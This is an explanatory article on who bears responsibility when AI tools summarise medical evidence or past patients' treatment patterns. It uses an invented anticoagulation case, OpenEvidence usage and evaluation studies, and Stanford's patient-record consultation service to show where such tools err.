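# Clinician responsibility when AI summarises medical evidence and treatment patterns

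## What the tools do and what clinicians answer for

Clinical decision support is software that gives a clinician information or recommendations about a particular patient's care. Older forms include alerts that warn of an interaction between two drugs. Newer forms use large language models, which are programs that learn from very large collections of text to write ordinary prose. A doctor types a question and gets a short answer within seconds. Some of these tools perform evidence synthesis, which means they combine the findings of many studies in the medical literature into one answer or recommendation. Others use the records of past patients to produce a treatment pattern, a summary of which treatments similar patients received and how they fared. With either kind, a licensed clinician still signs the prescription and is responsible for it.

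### One patient, two answers

An invented patient, aged 72, has atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm that raises the risk of stroke by allowing clots to form in the heart. She also has chronic kidney disease at stage 4 of 5. Her serum creatinine, a blood marker that rises as the kidneys fail, is 2.3 mg/dL, and her recorded weight is 64 kg. Her doctor has to decide whether she should take an anticoagulant, which makes clots less likely but bleeding more likely, and if so, which one and at what dose.

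A literature tool might return two sentences recommending apixaban over warfarin, at 5 mg twice daily, with citations to the main trial and the drug label. Both sources exist and support the statements they are cited for. The trial, ARISTOTLE, randomly assigned patients to one of the two drugs and found fewer strokes, less bleeding and fewer deaths on apixaban. FDA's *Highlights of Prescribing Information* for apixaban, revised in April 2025, sets the usual dose at 5 mg twice daily. It halves the dose for patients who meet at least two of three criteria: age 80 or over, weight 60 kg or under, and creatinine 1.5 mg/dL or over. The patient meets one of these, according to her record.

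The problem is that she could not have enrolled in the trial. Ajmal and Winkelmayer (2025), in *Atrial Fibrillation in Advanced CKD*, note that ARISTOTLE excluded anyone with a creatinine above 2.5 mg/dL or a creatinine clearance below 25 mL/min. Clearance estimates how fast the kidneys filter blood, and the drug trials calculated it with the Cockcroft–Gault formula: (140 − age) × weight ÷ (72 × creatinine), multiplied by 0.85 for women. Her clearance is about 22 mL/min.

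A patient-record tool would instead search a hospital's or an insurer's records for people like her who started one drug or the other, and count their outcomes. Published cohorts give a fair idea of the output. Ajmal and Winkelmayer describe one, from a large US insurer, of adults with atrial fibrillation and stage 4 or 5 kidney disease. The rate of major bleeding was 1.5 per 100 person-years on apixaban and 2.9 on warfarin, while rates of stroke and death were similar. These patients resemble her much more closely than those in ARISTOTLE did. But their doctors chose which drug they took, and the reasons for that choice can also affect the outcome.

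Both answers also omit the doctor's first decision, which is whether to give an anticoagulant at all. They only compare one anticoagulant with another. Ajmal and Winkelmayer conclude that the net benefit of anticoagulation over no anticoagulation in advanced kidney disease remains unknown, and that only placebo-controlled trials could settle it.

### How a literature tool composes its answer

Most literature tools use retrieval-augmented generation, a method in which a language model fetches documents, then writes an answer that cites them. *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine* (Kim, Sohn and colleagues, 2025) describes the standard design. Before anyone asks a question, the developers choose a library of articles, guidelines and textbooks, split it into passages and convert each passage into a vector, a long list of numbers that represents its meaning.

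The system also converts the doctor's question into a vector. The search step then ranks the passages by how closely their vectors point in the same direction as the question's, usually by cosine similarity (q·p ÷ (‖q‖‖p‖)), which equals 1 when the directions coincide. The selection step keeps the top few passages, 16 in the version that Kim and colleagues tested, and adds them to the model's input along with the question. The model writes its answer from these passages and from what it learned in training, and attaches citations to its statements. It uses only some of the passages, and the doctor does not see this second selection.

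The design lets developers add a new guideline to the library without retraining the model, and it gives the doctor a source to open. But the cosine formula measures only resemblance to the question, so a badly run study of the right drug in the wrong population can score very well.

Kim and colleagues had 18 medical experts inspect each stage for 200 questions, half from real patients and half in the style of the US licensing examination. Only 22 per cent of the retrieved passages were relevant, and for 31 per cent of the questions none were. On average, GPT-4o, one of the two models tested, cited 1.8 of the roughly 3.5 relevant passages available to it, along with 2.6 irrelevant ones. Its answers contained factual errors somewhat more often with retrieval than without. Filtering out irrelevant passages and rewriting the query before the search recovered much of the loss and, on harder question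 sets, gave better results than the models achieved unaided. The models are now old and the library included Wikipedia, so these rates should not be assumed to hold for current commercial products. But errors can still enter at the same stages, when the tool retrieves passages, chooses which to cite and writes the answer.

### Four kinds of error

One error is the missed study, where the search fails to find the evidence that matters or a filter discards it. *Iterative Multimodal Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medical Question Answering* (2026) sorts one newer system's wrong answers to examination questions by cause. In about 36 per cent of them, no relevant page reached the top hundred; in 20 per cent, a filter dropped a relevant page; and in 15 per cent, a rewritten query went off topic. So about seven in ten errors arose before the model had read anything useful, though a single rater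 did the sorting. For the invented patient, a missed study would mean an answer based on ARISTOTLE alone, without the cohorts in stage 4 disease. This error is hard to notice on screen because the citations show only what the search found. To catch it, the doctor would have to know the literature already or run a second search.

A misread study is easier to catch, provided someone opens it. In one of Kim and colleagues' examples, GPT-4o correctly judged a hormone level normal without retrieval but called it abnormal with retrieval, because a retrieved passage gave an upper limit that did not apply to the question. *Med-R³* (2025), which reports on another retrieval system, includes a case where the model treated an association described in the source as a cause. One of the cohorts that Ajmal and Winkelmayer discuss gives a hazard ratio of 0.99 for apixaban against warfarin in advanced kidney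 disease. The confidence interval runs from 0.68 to 1.45, which is compatible with anything from a third fewer events to nearly half as many again. The outcome also combined strokes with deaths, and deaths made up almost nine-tenths of the events in the cohort as a whole. A hasty reader or a model could wrongly summarise this result as "equally good at preventing stroke".

A tool can also apply a correct study to the wrong patient. ARISTOTLE is one example, and dosing rules provide others. Sorce, Ciuppa and colleagues (2026) point out in *Direct Oral Anticoagulants in the Cardiorenal Patient* that the criteria for halving the apixaban dose apply to atrial fibrillation but not to the treatment of clots in the veins or lungs, so the same frail patient correctly receives the low dose for one condition and the full dose for the other. Dosing advice also differs by country. At 64 kg, the invented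 patient gets 5 mg under the US label. The European Heart Rhythm Association's 2021 guide recommends 2.5 mg for anyone with a clearance below 30, as Sapapsap, Aree and colleagues (2026) report in *Standard- Versus Reduced-Dose Apixaban and Vitamin K Antagonists*. MedsInfo's *Eliquis PI*, the Australian product information, contraindicates the drug below 25. A tool could cite any of the three accurately and still mislead a doctor in another country.

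Last, a patient fact can be missing. Suppose the weight in the record is a year old, and this morning she weighed 58 kg at the clinic. She now meets two of the three US criteria, so her dose halves. The citations in the tool's answer are all still accurate, so the doctor can only find the mistake by checking the patient. The kidney estimate can cause a subtler error, because laboratories commonly report a figure from newer equations, while the dose thresholds come from Cockcroft–Gault. Sorce and colleagues estimate that the choice of equation changes the dose for 4 to 34 per cent of patients, depending on the drug.

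Genuine citations give limited assurance that an answer is reliable. In *User Beware*, Hambrick, Dubinsky and colleagues (2026) asked six freely available AI tools three questions about antibiotic doses in patients with kidney injury. OpenEvidence, a literature tool for clinicians, performed best. It always cited real, relevant sources, and its doses were scored as agreeing with the literature 94 per cent of the time. Yet when one investigator repeated the questions in fresh sessions, its recommended daily dose varied by 50 per cent on average, and only half of its answers mentioned any uncertainty. The test was small and used versions from the summer of 2025. Experts themselves accept a range of doses for these questions, but a doctor who asks the tool only once sees a single dose.

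### What clinical judgement adds

In *Evidence based medicine*, Sackett, Rosenberg and colleagues (1996) defined their subject as the "conscientious, explicit, and judicious use of current best evidence" in decisions about individual patients. They wrote that practising it means integrating the clinician's own expertise with the best research, and that neither is enough alone. They also noted that a doctor would have had to examine 19 articles a day, every day of the year, to keep up with general medicine, while British consultants reported reading for well under an hour a week. AI literature tools address that gap, which explains much of their appeal.

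The tools help less with clinical expertise, the other half of the definition. According to Sackett and colleagues, clinicians use that expertise to decide whether the research applies to the patient at all and, if so, how it should enter the decision. In the invented case, the clinician has to notice that the patient falls outside the main trial and judge how much the cohorts can make up for that. The clinician also has to find out what she wants. She may dread a stroke far more than a bleed, or the reverse. Warfarin would require regular blood tests, which might matter a lot to her if she lives two bus rides from the clinic. A tool can use this information only if someone has asked her for it and entered it.

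More searching will not resolve all of the uncertainty. Sapapsap and colleagues pooled nine studies with 65,976 patients and found no significant difference between the two apixaban doses in stroke or major bleeding. The higher dose was associated with fewer deaths in the full network of comparisons, but the difference was not significant in the studies that compared the doses directly, and the certainty of the evidence was mostly low. The doctor cannot wait for a better trial. She might start the lower dose and recheck kidney function in a few weeks, ask a nephrologist, or agree with the patient to hold off, and a competent colleague might choose differently. Whatever she decides, she can record her reasons, which a pasted summary does not include.

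### Four things called responsibility

Suppose the doctor accepts the tool's 5 mg dose, nobody notices that the weight is out of date, and the patient has a serious bleed. People will say the doctor is responsible, and they may mean any of four things.

They may mean that she made the decision. That is a factual claim, and here it is plainly true, even though the software framed the choice and supplied the number.

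When people say a clinician is responsible for a decision, they may mean accountability, the duty to explain and answer for it to patients, employers and licensing boards. A clinician who gets a dose wrong owes the patient an account of what happened and why, even if the patient came to no harm.

Liability is the narrower, legal duty to compensate for harm. In a negligence claim, it usually depends on whether the clinician met the standard of care, which is the care a reasonably competent clinician would give in the same circumstances. A bad outcome does not prove a breach, because a patient can bleed even when a careful doctor prescribes the correct dose. An employer or insurer can also have to pay the compensation, while only the doctor faces her licensing board.

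Moral blame depends on what the doctor knew, what she could have found out, and how much opportunity she had to check. A doctor with half an hour and a scale in the room seems more blameworthy than one whose hospital gave her twelve minutes and a tool that filled in the patient's weight without showing its date. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice without adequate checking, complicates the judgement because it can affect careful people too. *From Algorithm to Bedside* (Abdelqader, Alkhateeb and colleagues, 2026) cites mammography experiments in which incorrect AI suggestions swayed radiologists at every level of experience, the inexperienced most of all. If a lapse is that predictable, some of the blame may belong to whoever arranged the work without a way to catch it.

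The usual starting rule is that a clinician who acts on advice answers for the act, whether the advice came from a textbook, a colleague or a program. Abdelqader and colleagues observe that clinicians are accountable whether they follow an AI recommendation or override it, and that they usually cannot fully see how the model reached it. Vendors disclaim responsibility in their terms of service, and hospitals point to the vendors' certifications. Cao and colleagues (2026), in *From Agents to Governance*, expect clinicians to check each output against the patient's record and the established evidence, and want institutions to settle in advance what clinicians, hospitals and developers are each accountable for.

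The rule is fair only to the extent that clinicians can independently review the basis of a recommendation before deciding whether to follow it. To review one prescription for the hypothetical patient, the clinician would have to check ARISTOTLE's exclusion criteria, search again for cohorts with stage 4 kidney disease, reweigh the patient, and calculate creatinine clearance with the right formula.

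## OpenEvidence and the questions doctors put to it

OpenEvidence is the AI literature tool that US clinicians use most, and it gave the best answers in Hambrick and colleagues' small test of antibiotic doses. The first large study of what clinicians ask such a tool looked at OpenEvidence.

### The product

Clinicians sign up with a National Provider Identifier, the number the US government issues to health professionals. They can then ask unlimited questions for free, according to Infobae's *La herramienta de IA que muchos médicos estadounidenses están utilizando* (2026), which draws on an NBC News report. Each answer summarises published research and links to the papers and guidelines it cites. Mint's *OpenEvidence becomes go-to AI assistant for nearly 65% of US doctors*, based on the same report, describes a doctor who asked whether a patient's dangerously low potassium was a normal effect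 of a drug. Another doctor used the tool to confirm that diagnosing a spinal fracture required a CT scan instead of an X-ray.

OpenEvidence licenses much of its content from publishers. In a March press release, OpenEvidence (2026) named the *New England Journal of Medicine*, JAMA, the Cochrane Library and the National Comprehensive Cancer Network, which writes cancer guidelines, among its partners. The JAMA agreement covers the full text of 13 journals, according to Fierce Healthcare's *JAMA signs multi-year deal with OpenEvidence to inform AI-powered medical search engine*. Full text is useful because abstracts often omit details such as the kidney-function limits that would have excluded the invented patient from ARISTOTLE.

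Some hospitals now build the tool into their record systems. Mount Sinai in New York announced in March 2026 that doctors, nurses and pharmacists would be able to open it inside the electronic record, according to Exame's *OpenEvidence* (2026). Avvenire's *Tutte i nodi di OpenEvidence* (2026), citing the *Financial Times*, reports that NYU Langone, also in New York, formally integrated the tool after clinicians had already started using it on their own. A doctor who opens the tool in her hospital's record system, rather than choosing an app on her phone, may reasonably assume that her employer has vetted it.

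In its legal notice, the company states that the service is not meant to be a diagnostic platform or replace professional judgement, Infobae reports. But in the March press release, Daniel Nadler, the founder and chief executive, described a million consultations in one day as a million moments in which a patient received better, faster and more informed care. The release supports this with the number of consultations but includes no data on patients.

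OpenEvidence is free for clinicians because advertisers fund it. Realtid's *AI-tjänst för läkare exploderar i USA*, also citing the *Financial Times*, puts expected advertising revenue for 2026 at $400 million to $500 million and reports that the company has withdrawn from the European Union and the United Kingdom. Investors valued the company at $15 billion in September.

### What clinicians ask

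On 15 October 2026, JAMA published *Clinician Use of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Clinical Information Platform*, by Vishal Patel, Anupam Jena and colleagues. They analysed about 271 million queries that 952,008 verified US clinicians sent to OpenEvidence between January 2024 and June 2026, as TechTarget's *AI-based clinical intelligence is all the rage. But who is using it?* reports. Of these clinicians, 556,200 were physicians and the rest were nurse practitioners and physician assistants.

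The number of monthly users rose from 355 to 703,265, though the growth rate means little because the starting figure was so small. The share of users who returned the following month also rose, from about 70 per cent in early 2024 to 90 per cent in 2026, and average monthly queries per active user rose from 18 to 39.5. Multiplying the final user and query figures gives roughly 28 million queries in June 2026. According to Mint, the company had claimed almost 27 million "clinical encounters" for April, so its encounters look very much like individual questions. A doctor may ask several questions about one patient, or may ask questions to revise for an examination rather than to treat a patient.

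Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine* reports that Patel, Jena and colleagues used a large language model to classify the queries by purpose and topic. The classified sample contained 38.8 million queries, according to Arab48's *دراسة أميركية تكشف اتساع استخدام الذكاء الاصطناعي بين الأطباء* (2026). Any systematic mistake by the classifier would carry over into the percentages. A query consisting of a drug's name and the word "dose" also doesn't show whether a patient was waiting.

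Clinical decisions accounted for 51.9 per cent of physicians' queries. Treatment and management made up 33.1 per cent of all their queries and diagnosis 13.9 per cent. Arab48 reports that the treatment questions covered drug choice, dose adjustment, drug safety and complications. A question about the invented patient's anticoagulant would therefore fall into the largest clinical group. Nurse practitioners asked about treatment at a similar rate (34.3 per cent) and about diagnosis a little more often (17.3 per cent).

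Use was heaviest among early-career doctors. Yesil (2026), in *950,000 Clinicians Rely on AI for Treatment Decisions*, divides each group's share of use by its share of the workforce, so a ratio of 1 means use in proportion to numbers. Physicians within ten years of graduation had a ratio of 2.54, and residents and fellows, who are still in training, had 1.84. Most residents also graduated within the past ten years. If the broader group includes them, the heaviest users relative to their numbers are doctors who have recently finished training and usually no longer have a supervisor reviewing their orders. Among specialties, oncology and haematology had the highest ratio (2.00), followed by internal medicine (1.88) and family medicine (1.80), while radiology, orthopaedics and ophthalmology were all below 0.25.

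Many of the questions fell outside the doctor's own specialty. The share ranged from 35 per cent for oncologists and haematologists to 88 per cent for emergency physicians, with surgeons at about 70 per cent and anaesthesiologists at 73 per cent. The figure for emergency physicians may be too high, because a classifier that goes by topic would file a question about a heart attack under cardiology, even though heart attacks are part of an emergency doctor's ordinary work. That explanation works less well for surgeons, since a surgeon who asks about a patient's diabetes drugs is asking about something outside her field.

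The study did not measure the accuracy of the answers or what happened to patients. Three of its authors are OpenEvidence employees, and the company supplied the de-identified data, though it did not fund the work. JAMA's publisher also licenses content to the company. These ties are a reason for caution about how the authors framed the findings, but a weaker reason to doubt the counts, which come from server logs. The high share of out-of-specialty questions is also an unlikely result to choose for promoting the product.

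Rohan Khera, Kirsten Bibbins-Domingo and Joseph Ross wrote the accompanying editorial, *Engaging With Medical Evidence in the Age of AI*. Jeannot (2026) summarises its two warnings in *OpenEvidence*, a commentary for Swiss doctors. The first is that the tool may cite a source but misinterpret it, or cite one that does not apply to the patient. The second is that nobody yet knows whether ready-made summaries reinforce young doctors' learning or let them skip the effort that builds clinical reasoning. Khera and his colleagues conclude that easier access to information matters less than a better ability to understand, appraise and apply it.

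### How accurate the answers are

Jeannot also points out that most published evaluations test diagnosis or examination questions, while clinicians mostly ask about treatment. It is therefore still largely unknown how reliably the tools answer questions about drug choice or dose.

A review of 11 early evaluations of OpenEvidence, published in *npj Digital Medicine* in August 2026, found promising results but small samples and inconsistent methods, Exame reports. The reviewers asked for prospective studies in real clinics and for standard tests that could keep up with a continuously changing platform. In one Mayo Clinic study, OpenEvidence gave accurate, evidence-based recommendations in five patient cases but had a more limited effect on treatment decisions, according to Realtid. Mayo is an investor in the company, Avvenire notes. *OpenEvidence Errs on the Safe Side in a Structured Test*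 (Jia, Omar and colleagues, 2026) examined the platform's triage advice, its judgement of how urgently a patient needs care, and found that its errors tended towards caution.

Scores also depend heavily on how hard the questions are. Boing Boing's *Two-thirds of US doctors now ask an AI chatbot for treatment advice* (2026) relays NBC's account of an unpublished study in which OpenEvidence answered fewer than 45% of harder questions correctly, despite a perfect score on the US licensing examination.

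The largest comparison appeared in *Nature Medicine* on 12 June 2026. Eric Oermann and colleagues at NYU Langone and the University of Texas at Austin compared OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI, the chatbot version of a reference work that doctors have used for years, with the general models GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. TechTarget's *General-purpose AI beats out specialized clinical AI in some assessments* describes the three tests. The researchers gave each system 500 questions from MedQA, a set in the style of the licensing examination. They also used 500 items from HealthBench, which measures agreement with expert clinicians, and 100 real questions that physicians had put to a language model.

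| System | MedQA (% correct) | HealthBench (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97.4 | 79.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 94.2 | 88.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.2 | 77.0 |
| OpenEvidence | 89.6 | 62.6 |
| UpToDate Expert AI | 88.4 | 61.3 |

Claude and OpenEvidence differ by three questions out of 500 on MedQA, or 0.6 percentage points. OpenEvidence's own score has a sampling error of about 2.7 percentage points either way (1.96 × √(0.896 × 0.104 ÷ 500)), so the difference is almost no evidence that one is better than the other. The HealthBench gaps are much larger.

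Twelve clinicians rated the answers to the 100 real questions without knowing which system had produced each answer, and three clinicians rated each one. The general models scored higher on average and on most individual questions. The two specialised tools did about as well as the AI summary at the top of a Google search. Oermann and colleagues still considered the specialised tools likely to be safe for routine use, but their tests could not establish this because they involved no patients.

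*Generalist Versus Specialist* (Spichak, 2026) reports that both companies objected. OpenEvidence demanded a retraction and an apology, and alleged that the researchers had an undisclosed conflict of interest. The company said they had asked for access to its software to build a competing product, and that the paper appeared after OpenEvidence refused. Oermann replied that the team stood by the results and had disclosed its relevant interests as the journal and the university required.

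The company's technical complaint was that the general models may have seen the test questions and answers during training. This contamination is a serious problem for MedQA and HealthBench. EMARKETER's *GPT, Gemini, and Claude surpass medical AI tools in physician tests* points out that OpenAI, which makes GPT-5.2, also created HealthBench. A panel of three AI models marked the benchmark answers. The journal's reviewers had raised the contamination problem, and the researchers added the 100 real questions in response.

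Contamination is much less of a concern with those real questions, but they have other limitations. UpToDate said that the sample was small and impossible to reproduce, and that the test lacked a rigorous clinical standard for the right answer. The researchers published their marking scheme and some sample questions but not the full set, so nobody else can rerun the test. Marzyeh Ghassemi, an MIT researcher who took no part in the study, told Spichak that overall ratings favour general models because they write more fluently. She and Adam Rodman, a physician who directs AI programmes at a medical education centre, still found the test on real questions the most compelling part of the paper. Exame reports that in September *Nature Medicine* published correspondence questioning how widely the study's conclusions apply.

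Two weeks after the comparison appeared, Feng and colleagues (2026) reached the opposite result in *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*, with physicians scoring OpenEvidence highest on every measure. Feng's team released its questions publicly, which Oermann's team had not done. But OpenEvidence had approached a researcher about a new study within days of the *Nature Medicine* paper, supplied the data, helped plan how they were collected and paid the physicians who rated the answers. TechTarget's *OpenEvidence adds real-time evidence quality grading to AI*, citing the news site STAT, faults the company for not disclosing its role, but Spichak found that role in the preprint's disclosure statement. The two studies leave the ranking unsettled until a group with no stake in the outcome runs the current products on the same public questions.

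The published table may also pair newer general models with older answers from the specialised tools. Oermann's team submitted the paper on 1 December 2025, before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, so they must have updated at least part of the comparison during review. All three general models have since had successors. AFP reported the rollout of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in early September 2026, Reuters the launch of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 later that month, and 9to5Google the announcement of Google's Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September. OpenEvidence has kept changing too, so a hospital choosing a tool today cannot determine its current accuracy from the June scores.

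### EvidenceGrade

In July 2026 OpenEvidence added EvidenceGrade, which grades the sources cited in an answer. According to TechTarget, the software first checks whether the question comes down to a clear claim that evidence could support, and leaves out requests for definitions or summaries. It then rates each cited paper for quality, certainty and relevance, and assigns a letter from A to D. An A indicates rigorous systematic reviews, which gather and appraise all the studies on a question. A D can mean that the evidence comes from laboratory or animal work and that a doctor should not rely on it.

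The letters draw on GRADE, a framework that Cochrane, the World Health Organization and many guideline panels use. A GRADE panel normally judges the whole body of evidence for an outcome, such as stroke, and lowers its rating when studies conflict, estimates are imprecise or participants differ from the patients in question. EvidenceGrade instead attaches a letter to each paper, and several well-graded papers can still disagree with one another.

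In a July press release, OpenEvidence (2026) described the feature as grading "the Evidence, Not the Answers". The company argued that when a human reviewer approves answers in private, doctors must take the result on faith, whereas they can see an open grade and judge it for themselves. Its point about transparency is fair, but by saying that it doesn't grade answers, the company also concedes the main limitation, which is that an accurate grade for a paper doesn't show whether the tool summarised the paper correctly. Researchers at the University of Wisconsin found errors of this kind in OpenEvidence's answers about medications, including misread research and a dangerously high dose, according to UW School of Pharmacy's *UW Researchers Flag Errors in Popular AI Clinical Tool* (2026).

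A good grade can also make the wrong study more persuasive. A systematic review that includes ARISTOTLE could well earn an A, while the insurance cohort that better matches the invented patient would probably get a lower grade because it was not randomised. EvidenceGrade also rates relevance, which might put the cohort first if the doctor entered the patient's kidney function. If she asked only about apixaban and warfarin in atrial fibrillation, the trial would be well graded and relevant to her question, even though it excluded patients like hers.

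Samuel Finlayson, who leads medical AI at the company, called the feature a starting point that clinicians would help to refine. It should help most when an answer sounds confident but rests on weak evidence, such as an effect seen only in mice.

### Drug advertising

Drug makers have an obvious reason to advertise on a service where a third of physicians' questions concern treatment. An advertisement beside an answer about anticoagulants could reach a doctor a minute before she prescribes one, whereas a journal advertisement reaches her at some point in her week.

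Advertising could affect care in two ways. Commercial pressure could change the answer itself, for example by affecting which sources are chosen or how they are ranked. Or an advertisement beside a sound answer could influence what the doctor prescribes. In a commentary, Avvenire concedes that nobody claims advertising selects the therapies. It argues that a tool's source of income will eventually shape its priorities, and that patients have always needed to know who their adviser answers to.

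Nadler's recorded replies mostly concern trust. Asked about the mixed evaluations, he said there was no contest over which tool doctors use and trust. Avvenire objects that he was treating popularity as proof. In its July press release, the company wrote that doctors' daily use cannot be bought and that it had never paid a physician to use the product. It also cited the NOHARM study, in which doctors free to consult any tool chose OpenEvidence more often than all other external chatbots combined. Nadler says that discovering drugs from the existing literature would be worth far more than anything the company could charge hospitals and advertisers.

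These replies do not explain how the company keeps advertising separate from its answers. A firm that hopes to discover drugs also has another commercial interest in the field it advises on. Researchers could test for the influence of advertising by comparing answers about advertised drugs with answers about unadvertised competitors that have similar evidence. They could also show doctors the same answer with and without an advertisement and record what the doctors prescribe. The second experiment matters more, because an advertisement could change what doctors prescribe even if they checked every citation and found nothing wrong with the answer.

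### Checking an answer outside one's own field

TechTarget reports that doctors mostly searched for evidence, such as studies and guidelines, when their question fell within their specialty, and for information about diseases and medications when it fell outside. A cardiologist who asks about apixaban in advanced kidney disease probably wants the trial evidence, and may already remember which patients the ARISTOTLE trial excluded. A surgeon with a patient like this on her ward is more likely to want the dose.

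Jeannot warns that this raises the risk of automation bias, because doctors often use the tool for questions whose answers are hardest for them to check. He advises them to check any answer that guides treatment against the cited sources, and to be more careful the further the question is from their own practice. Some doctors already check the sources, including Kassel Galaty, an emergency physician who told NBC News that she usually clicks through to the papers.

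The surgeon can catch a misread study by opening the source, and an outdated weight by reweighing the patient, about as well as a cardiologist could. A poorly matched trial is harder for her to catch, because she has to know that kidney function matters here before she thinks to check the exclusion criteria. She is also less likely to notice that a study is missing.

She might otherwise have relied on memory or an older reference work, and the tool may well improve on both. Rodman told Spichak that he uses OpenEvidence for simple look-ups such as a drug dose and turns to a general model for a second opinion on a tricky case. But the tool's antibiotic doses changed from one session to the next in Hambrick and colleagues' test, so a dose is not always a simple look-up. Joel Selanikio, a paediatrician who prefers OpenEvidence to the general models, said it would be "crazy" to follow every recommendation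 it makes for every patient. He can say that with some confidence because he can compare its answers with his own clinical experience. A surgeon who prescribes an anticoagulant only twice a year for patients with failing kidneys has much less experience to draw on, and her most useful check may be a call to the hospital pharmacist.

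## Tools that show how similar patients were treated

Literature tools such as OpenEvidence can only report what somebody has already studied. When no study fits a patient, the hospital may still have records of similar patients, and a doctor can look up what happened to them. Doctors at Stanford did this for a child in early 2010, and their search inspired much of the later work on treatment patterns.

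### The lupus case

*Evidence-Based Medicine in the EMR Era* (Frankovich, Longhurst and Sutherland, 2011) describes a 13-year-old girl with lupus, a disease in which the immune system attacks the body's own organs. She arrived with an inflamed pancreas, heavy loss of protein in her urine and antibodies that can promote clotting. Her doctors feared a blood clot and considered an anticoagulant, but she needed a kidney biopsy, which the drug would make riskier, according to Stanford's account of the case (Digitale, 2011). They found no study of anticoagulation in a child like her. Colleagues told Frankovich that the drug probably wasn't necessary, but they had little evidence for this.

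Frankovich used a research database built from the hospital's electronic records. It already included 98 children with lupus whom her division had treated between October 2004 and July 2009. She searched their notes for words such as "thrombus" and "blood clot", and read the sentences around each match to see whether it was relevant. She looked for children with the clotting antibodies by searching for "aspirin", which the hospital gave to every child who had them, and then checking the laboratory results. The work took her less than four hours.

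Ten of the 98 children had developed a clot, including five of the eight with pancreatitis, compared with five of the other 90. Clots were also common in children with prolonged heavy protein loss (seven of 23). The antibodies, which had been one reason for concern, made no visible difference. The team gave the girl an anticoagulant within 24 hours of admission. Frankovich recalled in a KNKX radio report (2015) that everyone she showed the numbers to then favoured trying to prevent a clot.

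The girl did not develop a clot, and the drug did her no apparent harm, but she might have escaped a clot without it. Frankovich and her co-authors wrote that "we may never really know" whether they made the correct decision. The risk estimates were also based on small numbers, so their confidence intervals were wide. The relative risk of a clot was 11.8 with pancreatitis (95 per cent confidence interval 3.8 to 27), and the interval for prolonged protein loss ran from 3.3 to 96.

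The search also addressed only half of the decision. It estimated how often children like her developed clots, but it did not count bleeds or compare children who took an anticoagulant with those who did not. The doctors had to infer from their general knowledge of anticoagulants, not from the 98 records, that the drug would help her more than it hurt her. The inference was reasonable, and they were responsible for it.

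### From a button to a consultation

In *A 'green button' for using aggregate patient data*, Longhurst, Harrington and Shah (2014) proposed making such searches routine. Trials are expensive and often enrol a narrow range of patients. Under their proposal, a doctor whose patient fell outside that range would press a button in the electronic record to see how similar patients had fared. The name plays on the Blue Button, which lets patients view and download their own records, as Halamka explains in *Real-time big data analytics for clinical care*. Stanford Medicine's *On the button* describes the goal as helping physicians offer the "best-validated treatments available", but a count of past prescriptions can't show which treatments are best validated.

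Stanford started a service in 2017 that used people instead of the button. In *It is time to learn from patients like mine*, Gombar, Callahan and colleagues (2019) argued against self-serve AI tools that process the data out of sight and give the doctor a result. They wrote that an expert should stay involved because records are incomplete and biased and the statistical methods have limits. In *Using aggregate patient data at the bedside via an on-demand consultation service*, Callahan, Gombar and colleagues (2021) describe how the service's team of four worked.

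A doctor emailed a question, and a clinician trained in informatics interviewed her to define who counted as a similar patient. In one of Gombar and colleagues' examples, a doctor asked whether people with a mildly raised result on a particular blood test go on to develop cancer. The team turned "people" into adults with no history of blood cancer, "mildly raised" into a numerical range for each of two proteins, and "cancer" into a list of diagnosis codes. A different choice of cut-off would select different patients. For the invented patient with atrial fibrillation, somebody would have to decide whether "like her" means stage 4 kidney disease, a clearance between 20 and 25, or anyone with failing kidneys who is not on dialysis.

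The definition also limits which records the team can use, because larger databases often contain less about each person. Stanford's records covered 3.1 million people. Two insurance databases covered 124 million and 53 million, but insurance claims do not include laboratory results, so the team could not use them to select patients by creatinine level.

The team then had to decide what the patients would otherwise have received, whether that was another drug, a different dose or nothing. It tried to imitate a "target trial", a hypothetical randomised trial that would have answered the question. Such a design starts follow-up at the same point for both groups, for example at the first prescription. Otherwise, if patients had to survive three months before starting a drug, that drug would look protective.

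The team then adjusted for differences between the groups by matching each patient on one treatment with a similar patient on the other. A simple version matched on age, sex, length of record and year of entry. A more elaborate version used a propensity score, which is the estimated probability that a patient with given recorded characteristics would receive drug A:

e(x) = P(drug A | x)

Here x stands for the patient's earlier diagnoses, procedures and prescriptions. If two patients both had a 30 per cent chance of getting drug A and only one got it, comparing their outcomes is fairer than comparing the outcomes of two patients chosen at random.

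Finally, the team wrote a report and went through it with the doctor in person. The report gave the difference in outcomes with a confidence interval, and it showed and interpreted the results of both kinds of matching. The median wait was five days, and Callahan and colleagues estimated the cost at about $550 per consultation.

The service received 100 requests from 53 clinicians and completed 83. The other 17 failed for reasons such as missing data or too few patients. For ten of the 83, the doctor said she would treat a current or future patient differently, which Callahan and colleagues counted as a change in patient care. None of the ten came from the 29 requests about how patients fared on approved drugs, or from the four that compared treatments in understudied groups. Doctors mostly saw those answers as leads for research.

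Two of the requests that changed care asked only for a description. Neither required showing that one treatment worked better than another, which is the hardest thing to learn from records. One concerned a child with damage to several nerves. The team summarised the diagnoses and treatments of 118 patients of similar age. This summary and further tests suggested a reaction to a virus, and the child improved on steroids. For the other request, the team analysed about 16,000 results of a blood test for bacterial infection. They found that a positive result, at the cut-off in use, was not associated with a positive blood culture, and the hospital changed its protocol.

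### How a better drug can look worse

Records of how similar patients were treated make it hard to judge which treatment works better because of confounding by indication, distortion that arises when the reason a patient got a treatment also affects the outcome. In an invented example, 1,000 patients have the same disease, and 500 take drug A while 500 take drug B. Doctors consider drug A stronger and mostly keep it for severe cases.

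| Deaths | Drug A | Drug B |
|---|---|---|
| Mild cases | 4 of 100 (4%) | 24 of 400 (6%) |
| Severe cases | 80 of 400 (20%) | 25 of 100 (25%) |
| All cases | 84 of 500 (16.8%) | 49 of 500 (9.8%) |

Drug A had a lower death rate than drug B in both mild and severe cases, but a far higher death rate overall. This is because four-fifths of the patients on A were severely ill, compared with one-fifth of those on B, and severely ill patients died more often on either drug.

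If the record includes severity, adjustment repairs the comparison. Half of the 1,000 patients are mild cases and half severe, so the tool can estimate what would have happened if all of them had taken the same drug:

Drug A: 0.5 × 4% + 0.5 × 20% = 12%

Drug B: 0.5 × 6% + 0.5 × 25% = 15.5%

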